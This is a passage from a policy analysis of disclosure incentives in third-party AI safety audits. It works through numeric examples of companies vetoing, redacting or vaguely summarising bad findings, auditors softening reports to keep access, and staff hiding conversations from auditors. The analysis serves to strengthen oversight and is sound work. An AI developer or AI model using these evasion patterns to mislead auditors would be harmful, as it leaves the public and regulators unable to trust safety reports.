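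Unraveling also assumes that the company with the best result wants to stand out. According to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), this assumption fails in many settings, and the possible outcomes then range from full disclosure to none. An AI company with an unusually capable model might be content for people to think the model is average, since proof of its capability could help rivals or attract a regulator.

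Companies have room to be vague when customers can only choose whether or not to use an AI system. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that a seller may gain by withholding facts from a buyer who can buy only whole units, and something similar could happen here. Suppose customers accept any risk below 10 per cent, and companies publish the same summary for all 840 clean results: "The auditor made recommendations, and we are acting on them." If companies also use it for 48 of the 160 bad results, the risk for a system with this summary is 88 in 888, or 9.9 per cent. Customers who understand all this will still use these systems, even though the summary, which is true every time, hides 48 bad findings.

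That paper also finds that the same conditions can lead to full disclosure, a great deal of withholding or anything in between. So what companies publish depends partly on what readers expect. If customers treated a vague summary as a bad result, companies with good results would have a reason to be specific.

*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) has a slightly odd result in the other direction. It extends Dye's model to an audience that processes disclosures with some error, and finds that companies then disclose more often. Presumably bad news does less damage when readers don't take any single disclosure at face value. A company might therefore accept a harsh finding on page 60 of a technical report that it would fight in a press release.

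### Where the assumptions break

The example assumes that chance decides which systems get an audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect a good result. Suppose companies invite auditors to 60 per cent of the sound systems but only 10 per cent of the bad ones, and block any bad report. That leaves 484 clean reports, of which only 4 (0.8 per cent) cover systems with the problem. This selection therefore makes a clean report more reassuring about the system it covers, but it also makes the published reports a very poor guide to the industry. Someone who read all of them would think that serious problems were almost unknown, when one system in five has one.

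Silence after an announced audit is also less damning than in the example, because some audits produce no report for innocent reasons, such as the auditor running out of money or the company cancelling the product. If this happens to one clean audit in ten, the risk given silence is 67 per cent instead of 100 per cent. That is still alarming, but a company with a bad report can claim that one of these innocent reasons explains its silence.

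A fixed schedule, like the yearly one that Huawei's overseers had, makes the excuse less convincing. Illinois has put one into law with SB 315, which, as Charnock and colleagues note, requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. If the public can see when each audit was due, a missing result will be much harder to explain by saying that nobody examined the system.

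*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that auditors sometimes miss real problems and sometimes report problems that don't exist. If the auditor wrongly reports a problem in 5 per cent of the sound systems, she reports a problem 200 times, and 40 of those reports are wrong. A company that blocks one may sincerely believe it is stopping a false accusation, and one time in five it is right. This is a good reason to let companies object to a draft and to print the objection next to the finding, but a weak reason to give them a veto, which removes four correct reports for every mistaken one.

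The largest assumption is that readers know what the company was allowed to do to the report. The 4.8 per cent figure is right for a report that the company could veto but not edit, and too low for one that it could reword. Readers who don't know which power it had can't tell which figure to use. Stating the terms of publication can therefore be as useful to readers as another week of testing.

### When the auditor does the softening

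The formula gives the same risk whether the company or the auditor softens a bad finding. If the auditor softens half of her own bad reports because she wants to be invited back, the risk after a clean report is still 13 per cent. Taking away the company's veto or its right to edit doesn't help with this.

An auditor may soften her findings because she believes that her continued access is good for the public and justifies one mildly worded sentence, rather than out of greed or timidity.

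Suppose she expects to do ten more reviews at the company, and publishing a harsh finding would raise her chance of losing access by 20 percentage points. Publishing would then lose her two future reviews on average. In the example, a review uncovers a problem 16 per cent of the time, so suppressing the finding would be a bad trade, because she would give up one real finding to save about a third of a future one.

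If she expects 50 more reviews, she would lose 1.6 future findings by reporting this one honestly, so softening it looks worthwhile. But when she makes the next finding, she will still have a long relationship to protect, and so the same reason to soften that one too. If she keeps doing this, she will have excellent access for years while the public learns almost nothing from it. The company may still fix the problems she reports to it privately, which is a real benefit, but readers of her reports won't see the evidence.

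Softened wording misleads regular readers only if bad systems get the same words as good ones. If an auditor always writes "adequate" for sound safeguards and "still maturing" for hopeless ones, her regular readers will learn what each phrase means. Newcomers will still be misled, as will anyone who sees the phrase quoted in an advertisement. A published scale that defines each grade would let everyone understand her wording, and would make it more awkward for her to choose the wrong grade.

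Auditors also have a reason not to soften their reports, which is to protect their reputation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that companies usually look for a highly reputable auditor. But a soft report damages an auditor's reputation only if someone finds out. When the evidence is secret, that could take decades, as it did for some of the *Progressive* papers, or never happen.

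For auditors who work inside a company for long periods, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic review of the findings by people from the auditors' own organisation who don't work at the company. This takes little extra work and is probably quite effective against softening that comes from liking the company's staff. It is less effective against the fear of losing access, because the reviewers' organisation would lose it too.

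The company's staff may also censor themselves before the auditor starts writing, perhaps because they fear for their jobs or worry about the law. Charnock and colleagues add that staff could move sensitive conversations to channels the auditor can't see. The auditor then finds fewer problems and honestly reports fewer, which lowers D without leaving any trace in her drafts.

### What a redaction statement adds

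A redaction can be harmless, or it can remove a report's main finding. Suppose companies redact half of the 840 clean reports to protect ordinary trade secrets. They also cut the bad finding from 80 of the 160 bad reports, so that what remains looks clean. Readers then see 500 redacted reports that look clean, and 100 of these, or 20 per cent, are about systems with the problem, the same share as before any audit.

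If the auditor adds an honest sentence to each report saying whether anything material is missing, she can restore all the evidence about the risk that the redactions removed, without revealing a trade secret. She writes that nothing is missing from 420 of the reports, and the risk for these falls back to 4.8 per cent. Readers of the other 80 learn that something is missing, so they know that each of those systems has the problem. In practice, the sentence will rarely restore all the evidence, because an omission can be material without concealing a serious problem.

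The statement is reliable only if the auditor resists pressure. If she writes "nothing material" on 20 of the 80 reports where the company cut the bad finding, the risk when a report carries that phrase nearly doubles, to 9.1 per cent. She may feel more pressure over this sentence than over any other, since it can make readers suspicious.

A redaction statement can fail even when everyone is honest. It doesn't cover changes of emphasis or tone. A redaction usually counts as material if the missing text would change the auditor's own conclusions, but another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from that text. The statement may also cover less than it seems to. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and OpenAI first tried to agree on how to describe each redaction in the text. METR explained that the statement at the top covered only important omissions that the two sides could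 not agree how to describe.

A veto removes the redaction statement along with the report. Limiting the veto to findings that depend on confidential information would partly remedy this. METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it was free to publish the parts that relied only on information that had become public. An auditor with that right can at least publish tests that rely only on public information, and readers can then notice that the rest is missing.

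SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, has adopted stricter rules based on the AEF-1 standard. Developers may point out confidential business information in its reports, but they have no authority to redact results to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details itself and tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody can take its findings out of context, but only for results "where public disclosure is appropriate". If a company publishes a favourable summary of SecureBio's tests and SecureBio publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether SecureBio had no objection or thought its objection too dangerous to publish.
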